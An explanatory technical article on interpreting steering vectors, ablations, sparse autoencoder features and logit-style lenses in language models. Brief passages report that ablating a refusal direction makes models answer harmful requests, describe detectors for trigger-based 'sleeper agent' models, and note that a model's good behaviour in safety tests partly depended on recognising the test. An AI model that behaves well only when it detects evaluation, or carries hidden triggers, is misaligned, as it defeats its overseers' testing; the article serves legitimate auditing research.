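# Interpreting Directions and Edits in Language Models by Their Downstream Effects

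## Directions, interventions and what it means to interpret them

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a neural network, not just its inputs and outputs. Much of the work on language models uses interventions, in which a researcher changes something inside the model, runs it, and looks at how its behaviour differs. Small changes can have large effects. For example, adding a single vector to a chat model's internal state can make it refuse harmless requests, and removing that vector can make it answer harmful ones.

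A successful intervention doesn't establish what the vector means. To interpret it, researchers can compare the vector with others whose meaning they think they know, or they can trace how the intervention affects the rest of the model. The two approaches sometimes give different answers, and people who test models for safety have to decide which one to believe.

### The residual stream and the logits

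Take the input "The capital of France is". The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. From then on every token position carries its own running vector, the residual stream. Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each read the residual stream, compute something and add the result back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer l does this:

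hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (MLP output)

The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector above "is" can take in something from "France". The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately, and researchers often find factual recall there. Since layers only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier components have written. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, as most presentations do.)

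After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary and is the same for every prompt. This gives each token a raw score, called a logit. In the example, " Paris" should get a high logit and " banana" a low one. The model then converts the logits into probabilities.

Individual numbers in the residual stream are rarely interpretable on their own, because nothing in the architecture singles out its coordinate axes. Researchers instead look for directions, which are vectors in the stream that they take to represent a concept or behaviour. The linear representation hypothesis holds that many concepts correspond to such directions, and that the length of an activation's projection onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues consider the hypothesis a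 useful approximation with known counterexamples.

### Making, adding and removing a vector

The usual way to find a direction is subtraction. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), researchers ran a model on a pair of contrasting prompts, such as one about love and one about hate, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) extended the idea to many pairs:

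v = (average activation on prompts that show the behaviour) − (average activation on prompts that do not)

Averaging cancels what varies from prompt to prompt, such as the topic, and keeps what differs consistently between the two sets. The result, v, is a steering vector. To use it, a researcher replaces the activation h at some layer with h + αv. The number α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α reverses its direction.

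*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computes a vector for each concept in the open model Gemma3-27B. It gives the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept word, records the residual stream at the last token, and subtracts the average over 100 unrelated nouns. Each vector has 5,376 numbers. Most of the experiments add the vector at layer 37 with a strength of 4.

Any sufficiently strong intervention will change something in the output, and if the strength α is too large, the text becomes incoherent whatever the vector represents. Careful experiments therefore include a matched-norm control, which is a second intervention of the same size along a random or unrelated direction. If the control has the same effect, the concept did not cause it.

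Ablation, the other basic operation, replaces h with h − (h · r)r, where r is a direction scaled to length one. This sets the component along r to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to r unchanged. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies both operations to refusal, adding a refusal direction to induce it and projecting the direction out to suppress it. Adding a direction shifts h by the same amount on every prompt, including prompts where the concept is absent, whereas ablation removes only the component already present and leaves h unchanged if that component is zero.

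Researchers also swap activations between two runs of a model, and they fine-tune models, which means training the weights further on new examples. Fine-tuning changes the computation in many layers at once. It doesn't produce a vector directly, so researchers who want a direction have to compare the activations or weights from before and after fine-tuning.

### Sparse autoencoders

A steering vector usually mixes several things, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common tool for taking such mixtures apart. It is a separate small network, and researchers train it to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

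h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + b

Each dictionary entry is a feature. Its encoder computes the coefficient a from h, and a is zero for most features on any given token. The feature contributes its decoder direction f, scaled by a, to the sum, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the coefficients, so the network learns to reconstruct h, imperfectly, from few active features. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a typical dictionary has 16 to 128 times as many entries as the stream has dimensions. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the passages on which it is most active and writes a short description, such as "French cities". The label therefore describes what activates the encoder, and the labeller may not have tested what adding the decoder direction to the stream does.

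### Two kinds of reading

A direction-based reading computes an interpretation from v and a fixed set of reference vectors, without running the later layers. If the reference vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix U, v is described by the tokens with the highest scores in Uv. This is called vocabulary projection, or the logit lens when v is an intermediate activation from an actual prompt. If the reference vectors are the decoder directions of an SAE, a researcher looks for a few features whose weighted sum approximates v. Gradient pursuit does this with non-negative weights. Both computations take little compute, and for a given v they return the same result whatever the prompt, because neither uses the prompt as input.

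An effect-based reading starts from a difference between two runs. Let F be anything measurable downstream: one logit, the state of a later layer, a score for the whole response. Then the effect of the vector is

ΔF = F(run with h + αv) − F(run with h)

and the interpretation describes ΔF. The answer now depends on the prompt, the layer and the strength. It also costs at least one extra run for every vector. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat gradients as a fast substitute: for a small push, ΔF is approximately α(g · v), where g is the gradient of F with respect to h, the list of slopes that gives how fast F changes as each number in h changes. The error in that estimate grows roughly with the square of the push, so it is least dependable at the strengths that steering usually needs.

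The methods differ in how much of the later model they include. Vocabulary projection includes only the final matrix. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) includes slightly more. It multiplies steering vectors for refusal by the fixed weights of individual attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. This gives the vector a head would pass on, which is then projected onto the vocabulary. The computation includes one downstream component but no prompt, so it is on the border between the two kinds of reading.

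The Jacobian lens (J-lens) gives a linear estimate of a vector's downstream effects. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that relates a small change at one layer to the change it causes at a later one, and averages this matrix over many prompts before reading off tokens. The result estimates what a vector tends to do across contexts, but doesn't show what it does in a particular context.

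The effect furthest downstream is the model's full response. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) steered a model with each vector, collected its responses to a set of general instructions, and showed a second language model the steered and unsteered responses side by side. The second model then named the concept that seemed to separate them. An interpretation made this way depends on every layer after the steered one, the choice of instructions, and the second model's guesswork.

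Some methods do not fit on this line because they interpret a direction through upstream text. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a system that explains a direction by generating example texts for it. Given eight such texts, a judge model picked the right concept out of ten candidates significantly more often than it did with the J-lens or with passages found by searching a corpus. This is a good result for naming the concept behind a vector, but it does not measure the vector's downstream effects.

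### Three questions inside one

Someone who asks what a vector means may want to know what the model was representing when the researcher extracted the vector, what adding it does, or whether the model ordinarily uses it. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

The subtraction recipe puts everything that differs consistently between the two sets of prompts into v, so identifying what the model was representing is harder than the recipe suggests. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, on which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters, so that A meant "normal", B "expected" and C "taboo". After subtracting the effect of random vectors of equal length, they found that steering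 shifted the scores by 3.07 towards the letters of the original key and by 0.97 away from the intended meaning. They had recorded the model's state when it was about to write a letter, so the vector contained information about that letter. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length accounted for 96.3% of the letter effect. On another dataset, Social Chemistry 101, the vectors followed meaning more than letters, so the confusion is not inevitable, but a vector's name is not enough to rule it out.

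Even a vector that tracks a concept well may have the opposite of the expected effect when added. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied vectors in the outputs of attention heads in three open models. Given one wealth-seeking answer and one other answer, one of their vectors in Qwen 2.5 14B scored the wealth-seeking answer higher 97% of the time. Yet adding this vector made the model less likely to give wealth-seeking answers, and the effect grew steadily with the vector's strength. They found such inverted vectors for all fifteen combinations of model and concept that they tried. Because they searched specifically for inverted vectors, their results are evidence that inversion exists but don't show how common it is.

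It is also difficult to infer a representation from its effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that later layers are insensitive to many directions, so adding any of these to v leaves the behaviour unchanged. Infinitely many vectors therefore have the same effect, though an interpretation based on direction may describe them differently.

Whether the model ordinarily uses the vector is a separate question. The residual stream can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later component uses, and adding a vector can affect the output through pathways that normal prompts never activate. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common interventions often push activations outside the range that natural inputs produce. They also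 constructed examples in which the altered activations produce the expected output through otherwise inactive pathways. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in pretrained language models. On a gender task with certain of these pathways present, 81–100% of the successful interventions found by an optimisation method worked mainly through them.

Ablation comes closer to testing what the model ordinarily uses, because it removes something already there. If performance drops, and the removal did not damage other information, the model was probably relying on what was removed. If performance doesn't change, the result is ambiguous because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a redundant copy elsewhere may have preserved the behaviour.

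### Why an auditor needs to know which

A safety auditor looks for behaviour that may not appear in a model's ordinary answers. Which of the three questions matters depends on what the auditor plans to do next.

A direction that represents a behaviour can serve as an alarm for it, even if the model does not use that direction for anything. Barez and colleagues describe a detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 for "sleeper agents", which are model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden behaviour) that show the behaviour when a trigger appears in the prompt. The detector was a single direction, made by subtracting average activations, and it separated triggered from untriggered inputs with a score above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Suppressing a behaviour also depends on how the direction affects the model's output. An auditor who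 subtracted an inverted vector of the kind Torop and colleagues found would strengthen the trait they meant to suppress.

The hardest cases concern evaluation awareness, a model's internal or stated recognition that it is being tested. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in intermediate readouts during safety evaluations. Ablating the corresponding representations could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The readout alone would have supported the claim that the model registered the test, but the ablation supports the more worrying claim that its good behaviour in the test partly depended on this recognition. If adding a large vector had produced the same misbehaviour, the vector itself might have created it, and the test would not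 have settled how the model behaves outside the laboratory.

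## Why a vector's direction and its effect can disagree

A vector added at a middle layer can change the logits directly, because later layers only add to the residual stream and the vector is still there at the end. It can also change what the later layers write, because they read the altered stream. The direct effect can be worked out from the vector's direction alone, but the change in what later layers write also depends on their weights and on everything else in the stream.

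### Direct and indirect paths

Let F be the function that the later layers compute, from the residual stream h at the steered layer to the final residual stream. Adding αv changes the final stream by

F(h + αv) − F(h) = αv + R(α, h)

The term αv is the direct path, which carries the vector unchanged to the end. R contains the indirect paths, which are the changes the vector causes in the output of each later attention or MLP block. Multiplying αv and R each by the unembedding matrix U gives their contributions to the logits.

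Vocabulary projection computes Uv, so it covers only the direct path. The logit lens has the same limitation when applied to an ordinary activation. *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) writes the full logits as the unembedding of the sum of h and all later updates, and the logit lens as the unembedding of h alone.

For a small push, the change is approximately αJ(h)v, where J(h) is the Jacobian of F at h. The Jacobian splits the same way, into J(h) = I + B(h). The identity matrix I returns v unchanged, and B(h) is the combined first-order response of the later blocks. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the J-lens, which uses an averaged Jacobian, reduces to the logit lens if that average equals I.

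Attention creates two kinds of indirect path. A head may transform part of v with its own weights and copy the result to another position. Or v may change which tokens the head attends to, so that the head copies information from another token, and that information needn't resemble v. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates transformers into readable programs, describes an MLP whose output affects the prediction through a later attention head. Interpreting that output correctly requires multiplying it by the head's weights before projecting it onto the vocabulary. Projecting it without this step captures a side effect on the direct path and gives an interpretation the paper calls "illusory".

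The equations above leave out the rescaling step just before the unembedding, but this seems to matter little. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked its vocabulary projections against path patching, which can replace a component's output along its direct path to the logits while leaving the other paths unchanged. The results differed only in magnitude. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) similarly finds that in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 the omitted step acts much like multiplication by a single number. Vocabulary projection is therefore a fair estimate of the direct path's effect, and its main weakness is that it leaves out R.

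R can also oppose the direct path. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating an attention layer sometimes caused a later attention layer to contribute more to the logits, which partly made up for the loss. In those cases, the ablated layer's direct contribution was larger than the ablation's total effect.

### An example with two numbers

Take a network whose residual stream has two numbers, (h₁, h₂), and which has one layer left to run. That layer adds 3·ReLU(h₂ − 1) to h₁. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the layer does nothing until h₂ exceeds 1. The logit for "yes" reads the final value of h₁:

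yes = h₁ + 3·ReLU(h₂ − 1)

Now we steer with v = (0, 1). The vector has no h₁ component, so its vocabulary projection onto "yes" is 0. The table compares three predictions of the change in the "yes" logit with the actual change, for two starting states and two steering strengths.

| Starting state | α | Vocabulary projection | Jacobian at that state | Average of the two Jacobians | Actual change |
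|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 6 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 3 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |

From (0, 0), adding 1 unit of v brings h₂ exactly to the threshold, so the logit doesn't change. Adding 3 units takes h₂ past the threshold by 2, and the layer multiplies this excess by 3, adding 6 to the logit. At (0, 2), h₂ is already past the threshold, so each added unit of v raises the logit by 3.

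The same vector at the same strength therefore does nothing in one context and has a clear effect in another, so no fixed description of v can be right about both. In real models, even the sign of the effect can vary. Torop and colleagues cite work by Tan and colleagues in which steering had the intended effect on most inputs but the opposite effect on 3% to 50% of them, depending on the model, dataset and layer.

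The effect also depends on the strength of the push. At (0, 0), the local Jacobian predicts the effect exactly for α = 1 but misses it entirely for α = 3, because a derivative at one point doesn't reflect a threshold further along. A researcher who tested v only with small pushes in that context would wrongly conclude that v has no effect on the later layer.

Averaging the Jacobians gives 1.5, which is the correct mean of the two effects at α = 1 but not the effect in either context. At α = 3, the averaged Jacobian predicts a mean change of 4.5, but the actual mean is 7.5.

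Dose matters even without later layers. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified model in which the logits are W(h + αv) for a fixed matrix W, so the vector acts only through the direct path. Every logit then changes linearly with α, but the probabilities don't. For most tokens, the probability rises to a peak and then falls. A token gains probability only while its logit's slope is above the average slope of all the logits, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. As α grows, the tokens with the largest slopes take up more of the probability, so this average rises and exceeds the slopes of more and more tokens.

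They proved that tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it, and that the position of each peak depends on the context. Experiments on eleven language models supported the theory. In such a model, the token at the top of a vocabulary projection list therefore becomes the most likely at very large α, but a token lower down may gain more at a moderate strength.

### Similar vectors with opposite effects

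Researchers often compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the two-number network, the vectors (1.55, −0.35) and (1.45, −0.65) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Vocabulary projection gives both positive scores for "yes", 1.55 and 1.45. At the state (0, 2), where the "yes" logit starts at 3, adding the first vector raises the logit to 3.5 and adding the second lowers it to 2.5. The second vector reduces h₂ by 0.3 more than the first, and the final layer multiplies that difference by 3.

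Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, generalise this kind of case. They want to know when features from two separately trained SAEs count as the same feature, and they define three measures. Write aⱼ for the coefficient of feature j on a given input, fⱼ for its decoder direction (scaled to length one) and eⱼ for the change in the model's output after removing aⱼfⱼ from the activation. With E for an average over inputs, the measures for features j and k are:

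- Decoder similarity: fⱼ · fₖ
- Activation similarity: E[aⱼaₖ] / √(E[aⱼ²] E[aₖ²])
- Causal similarity: E[eⱼ · eₖ] / √(E[|eⱼ|²] E[|eₖ|²])

Decoder similarity compares the directions the features write, activation similarity compares when they are active, and causal similarity compares how they change the output. Decoder and activation similarity don't constrain each other. Two features can share a direction but never be active together, if one is active only for small values along it and the other only for large values. It is also possible for two perpendicular features to be active on exactly the same inputs.

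If the Jacobian J from the activation to the output is the same for every input, causal similarity has a simple first-order form:

causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine between Jfⱼ and Jfₖ

The cosine here is between the vectors after the rest of the network has acted on them, and J can change the angle between them completely. In the paper's extreme case, the later network ignores a direction u but responds to a perpendicular direction w, and two decoder directions are proportional to u + εw and u − εw. With ε = 0.1, their cosine similarity is 0.98, but the large shared part has no effect on the output and the small remaining parts have opposite effects. The causal similarity is therefore exactly minus the activation similarity. J can also map two perpendicular directions to the same effect. This is relevant to fine-tuning, where separately learned vectors can have low cosine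 similarity and still change behaviour in similar ways.

Features that are always active together can also have opposite effects. Suppose one SAE has separate features for animals and for dogs, while another SAE replaces both with a combined feature whenever the animal is a dog. The dog feature and the combined feature are active on the same tokens in fixed proportion, so their activation similarity is 1. Suppose also that the animal direction raises some output, the dog direction lowers it by the same amount per unit, and the animal coefficient is twice the dog coefficient on dog tokens. The combined feature then raises the output while the dog feature lowers it, so their causal similarity is −1.

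These constructions show what is possible but not how often it happens, because Suvorikova and colleagues measured only decoder and activation similarity in real models. Even those two measures disagreed noticeably. They trained five 64-feature SAEs on TinyStories-1M, a very small model trained on children's stories, using the same data but different random seeds. When they matched the features of two SAEs as closely as possible, the average decoder similarity was 0.41 and the average activation similarity was 0.57. Only 1.1% of features had a counterpart with decoder similarity of at least 0.7, while 29–31% had one with activation similarity that high.

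Part of that gap probably comes from the definition of activation similarity. In these SAEs, 16 of the 64 features are active at every token, so even unrelated features overlap a lot. With ordinary correlation, which subtracts each feature's average first, the matched score drops from 0.57 to 0.48.

The matches were also often lopsided. One feature that responded to "mom", "dad" and "my" had 99% of its activity matched to a similar feature in another SAE, but this accounted for only 55% of the other feature's activity. In larger models, including GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the least active features held about 10% of total activation energy but produced 28–40% of the mismatch.

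A related gap appears in comparisons of whole networks. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani, 2026) argues that two sets of representations can match in activation space and still differ in how sensitive they are to small changes in the input. The paper studies image models and recordings from mouse visual cortex.

### Detecting a concept and writing it

When a concept lies along a direction v, v is also the best direction for detecting it only if nothing else in the activation varies with the concept. A commenter on an interpretability post by Apollo Research, discussed below, objected that v should be the best detector because the concept lies along it.

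Suppose an activation is (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated noise. The best detector is (1, −1), because its dot product with the activation is c + n − n = c. But the concept changes the activation along (1, 0). Adding (1, 0) raises c by 1 and leaves n alone, whereas adding the detector has the same effect as raising c by 2 and lowering n by 1. The detector's second number cancels noise when the detector is used to read the activation, but causes an unwanted change in n when the detector is added to it.

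In general, the best linear detector under standard assumptions is Σ⁻¹Δμ. Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance within each group, which describes how activations vary while the concept stays fixed. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied a family of directions between this detector and the plain difference Δμ:

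w proportional to (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

A small λ keeps the noise cancellation, and a very large λ gives back Δμ. The experiments tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They measured how well each direction detected the concept and how much it steered the model. They compared steering effects at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so a direction couldn't appear to steer better just by disturbing the model more.

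Detection was best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension. At that setting, a text with the concept scored higher than a text without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for Δμ. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times larger. This gap between the two best values appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

How much this matters depends on the concept. The best truthfulness detector changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as Δμ did, while the best sentiment detector steered about as well as Δμ. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% better still, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third when the detection and steering texts matched.

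Detectors don't always steer badly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions. The direction that best separated the cases reached only 0.156 on the paper's measure of steering success and caused refusals and repetition. An average of four detectors, one for each type of conflict, reached 0.530.

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) call the mismatch between detecting a feature and controlling it the "predict/control discrepancy". They note that one cause may be that a detector can pick up correlations that play no causal role. They also suggest that a model may have several features for something like toxicity, and that controlling toxicity could require a particular combination of them, which researchers would have to find by experiment.

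Noise and multiple features explain why a good detector might steer weakly, but they don't obviously explain the inverted vectors of Torop and colleagues, which detect a concept well and suppress it when added. Torop and colleagues steered one attention head and measured the change in later heads' scores for the same concept, relative to how much those scores normally vary. Ordinary steering vectors raised the later scores, while inverted vectors lowered them, as if the concept were absent. This drop appeared before the model had generated any text. The researchers treat it as a diagnostic sign of inversion, not an explanation.

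The check is still a useful sign, since reversing the vectors it flagged improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. It requires part of the network downstream of the vector. This supports the view, which Torop and colleagues attribute to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), that a direction found by detection is a hypothesis about what the model uses and still has to be tested.

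### Can activations alone show what a model uses?

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes a broader argument about methods that break up the activations of one layer in isolation, as a standard SAE does. According to the post, these methods tend to find features of the activations, which are patterns that describe the activations compactly. Researchers want features of the model, which are the quantities its later computations use. The argument has four premises.

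The first premise is that activations contain patterns the model never uses. Suppose a model receives pairs (x, y) that always fall on a complicated curve, but computes its answer as if x and y were independent. The curve will show up in the activations, and a sparse autoencoder may describe it in detail, though no computation depends on it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) is consistent with this. A random network has learned nothing about the concepts in its input, so if its features get interpretability scores as high as a trained network's, the scores must largely reflect the data.

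Several commenters replied that interventions can show whether a model uses a pattern, since altering an unused pattern should leave the output unchanged. Another commenter answered that this test is too weak to identify the right feature. A direction close to one the model uses will also have an effect, and it is hard to say what the ideal effect would be.

Second, even where the model uses a region of activation space, it may divide that region differently from the SAE. The post describes a hypothetical curve in ten dimensions that an SAE covers with 500 features, one for each short segment. The model might use only 100 directions, covering most of the curve coarsely and the few parts that matter later more finely. We can identify those parts only by studying the later computations.

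The third premise is that sparsity can favour the wrong features. Suppose a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features will learn one for each combination, because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two. A commenter objected that researchers could notice the colour-and-shape structure without looking at later layers. Apollo Research agreed, and also accepted that SAEs sometimes learn the separate factors. But finding that structure in the activations doesn't establish that the model uses it, and a model might use the combinations because they suit a later computation.

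The last premise is that computing something also produces by-products in the activations. Ten neurons can approximate x² if the next layer adds up their outputs with suitable weights. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space then matters, and the other nine are by-products. The activations alone don't show which direction matters. According to the post, this problem is likely to be worse in a large model with many such computations in overlapping sets of neurons, where the by-products might even look interpretable. One commenter tried the x² case and found that the main directions of variation in the activations didn't reveal the right direction. The gradients of the output did, because each gradient is a multiple of it.

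The conclusion is hard to dispute in its minimal form, which is that activations at one layer don't logically determine what later layers do with them. If the final layer of the two-number network multiplied by 0 instead of 3, every activation at the steered layer would be the same, but v would have no effect. Training adjusts all the layers together, though, so in practice activations may still be good evidence of how later layers use them. The post acknowledges that it has no conclusive argument, which is why its title includes "may be".

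The main disagreement in the comments was about how much a mismatch matters. One critic argued that the concepts an SAE finds would be valuable even if the model divided them up differently. For example, the combined effects of "red square" and "red circle" should add up to the effect of "red". The authors answered that the same defence would apply to the model's raw neurons, which represent everything without error. The critic replied that people can't read raw neurons, and that finding concepts people can read is most of the point of an SAE. This defence is reasonable for someone who wants to know which concepts are present, but much weaker for someone who plans to add or remove a feature and needs to predict what will happen.

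Apollo Research suggests also using other layers, gradients or the weights. Adding layers isn't enough, as a commenter noted and the authors agreed, because a layer that only rotates the (x, y) curve preserves it, so a method trained on both layers would still find the unused pattern. Studying the weights without the activations also falls short, according to another commenter, because the same weights could be safe on one set of inputs and unsafe on another. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tries to combine the two, since identifying a feature in the activations doesn't reveal which weights create or use it. Its method splits activations and weights together, using one sparse set of coefficients both to define the activation features and to switch the corresponding pieces of the weights on and off.

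## Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary

The quickest way to interpret a vector is to treat it as the final residual stream, apply the model's last steps to it, and see which tokens score highest. This works well for some vectors and badly for others, and researchers can't always tell which from the list of tokens.

### From a vector to a list of tokens

Before the unembedding, most current models divide the final residual stream by its overall size and multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes this normalisation as

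N(z) = Γz / r(z)

where r(z) is the root mean square of the numbers in z, and Γ holds the gains. To project a vector, a researcher normalises it in this way, multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix U to get one score per token, and sorts the tokens by score.

The logit lens, which applies these steps to ordinary activations, comes from nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020). That post projected the activations at successive layers of a 48-layer version of GPT-2. The top tokens were sometimes nonsense in very early layers, but later became plausible guesses and often came close to the final prediction well before the last layer. For the text "GPT-3, an aut", for example, the top token was "oreceptor" at first and only later the correct "oregressive". Turning an activation's scores into probabilities makes sense because an activation is a complete state of the kind that the unembedding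 normally receives.

Researchers also project vectors that aren't complete states. Zhang and colleagues describe neurons whose output weights project onto clusters of related words, such as "press", "news" and "media". They also describe attention heads whose output projects onto the name the model should write next, and others that lower the correct name's score. An SAE feature's decoder direction might project onto "food", and some researchers use this projection to label the feature by its output.

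For a steering vector, both ends of the ranking are informative. Through the direct path, the vector raises the tokens at the top and lowers those at the bottom, and reversing the vector swaps the two lists. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports both ends for its directions, although it scores them with the J-lens. Both ends also matter for neurons, since in many current models a neuron's activation can be negative, and the neuron then promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list.

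Steering vectors, decoder directions and weight vectors have no natural scale. Dividing v by r(v) gives the same result for v and 10v, although adding 10v to the model has a much larger effect. The order of the tokens is still meaningful, but their probabilities are not.

When a researcher adds v to the stream, the model divides by the size of the whole stream instead. Let z be the final stream on some prompt, and let uⱼ be the row of U for token j with the gains multiplied in. For a small strength α, the direct path changes the logit of token j by about

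(α / r(z)) × uⱼ · (v − cz), where c = (z · v) / (z · z)

Here cz is the part of v that lies along z. Normalisation cancels it, because lengthening the stream without changing its direction does not affect the output. Ranking tokens by uⱼ · v is therefore right when v is nearly perpendicular to the final stream, and otherwise has an error that depends on the prompt. In the models researchers have checked, this error seems small compared with the error from leaving out the later layers.

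### Do the layers share coordinates?

Projection assumes that middle layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last one. If the direction for " Paris" at layer 20 differs from the direction that U maps to " Paris", the list will be wrong even if the activation represents Paris.

As nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate the vector at every layer and still compute the same outputs. The rotations would preserve all the information, but intermediate readouts would make no sense. This is unlikely in transformers because each layer adds to its input, so it can easily leave the existing coordinates unchanged. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes spread across the layers. These are only tendencies, and they are stronger in some models than in others.

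In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens works badly on several models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token in more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

The logit lens favours some tokens regardless of the input. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction over a large body of text differed from the model's average final prediction by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits. A token near the top of a logit lens list can therefore be one that appears there for almost any input. Comparing the list with those for unrelated inputs is a simple way to check.

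Part of the cause seems to be that activations drift gradually across layers. Belrose and colleagues found that the more layers separate two activations, the less similar their patterns of variation are, even after removing a few dimensions with unusually high variance. This drift may matter little in some models. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026) found that the logit lens ranked the right tokens roughly 100 times higher than the J-lens did, although the J-lens is meant to correct for such changes.

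A concept that takes several tokens to write has no row in U, so neither projection onto the vocabulary nor the J-lens can read it out directly. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies whether AI agents that give in to a majority still represent their original premise, works around this by looking for the first token of each main word in a name, leaving out generic words such as "University". It counts a hit if any of these tokens ranks in the top 100. It then subtracts the hit rate for a control name, because the first token of a name may also begin many other words. This method doesn't work for a behaviour that has no usual name, such as changing one's approach after a failed calculation.

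### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a correction. For each layer, it learns a matrix A and a vector b, and applies them before the usual projection:

tuned lens(h) = logit lens(Ah + b)

The vector b represents what the later layers add on average, and A converts the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Training adjusts only A and b, so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The resulting readouts were much less biased than those of the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family tested.

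This kind of fit is correlational, so it can predict the output well without describing how the later layers use h. Suppose a model answers a question in two steps, with a middle layer representing the intermediate result and a later layer using it to look up the answer. If that intermediate result is usually followed by the same answer, the fitted matrix can convert one directly into the other. The readout then shows the answer at a layer where the model has only the intermediate result. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes the J-lens as a response to this problem, because the tuned lens tends to show the final answer too early on prompts with unstated intermediate steps.

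The fit can also give weight to patterns that the model never uses, if they correlate with patterns it does use. If a steering vector changes only an unused pattern, the tuned lens may predict an effect that doesn't occur.

Belrose and colleagues tested how much their tuned lens relied on directions that the model doesn't use. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's predictions, then removed the same directions from the model itself. The sizes of the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. They found no direction that had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. This suggests that the model also uses the directions on which the lens relies most, but a steering vector may point in a different direction.

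### Comparing projections with measured effects

In a second experiment, Belrose and colleagues tested whether a lens's prediction and the model's output also change in the same way when they edited an activation. In Pythia 160M, they took the ten directions with the most influence on the lens and replaced the activation's component in those directions with the component from a different text. The two changes agreed more closely at later layers, and at every layer they agreed somewhat more closely for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

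In *Steer-to-Detect*, Liang and Li (2026) made a more direct comparison for a steering vector. They trained the vector so that adding it at an intermediate layer of a fixed model moves the later activations for human-written and AI-generated texts further apart, making the texts easier to distinguish. They then interpreted a vector for Llama-3-8B using 512 pairs of texts held out from training.

The vocabulary projection was unreadable. The top tokens included incomplete words and fragments from several languages, and the highest absolute cosine similarity with any token was 0.074. That is close to chance. If Llama-3-8B's 128,256 token vectors were independent and random in its 4,096-dimensional residual stream, the best match for a random direction would have a similarity of about 0.07. Real token vectors aren't independent, so this is only a rough baseline.

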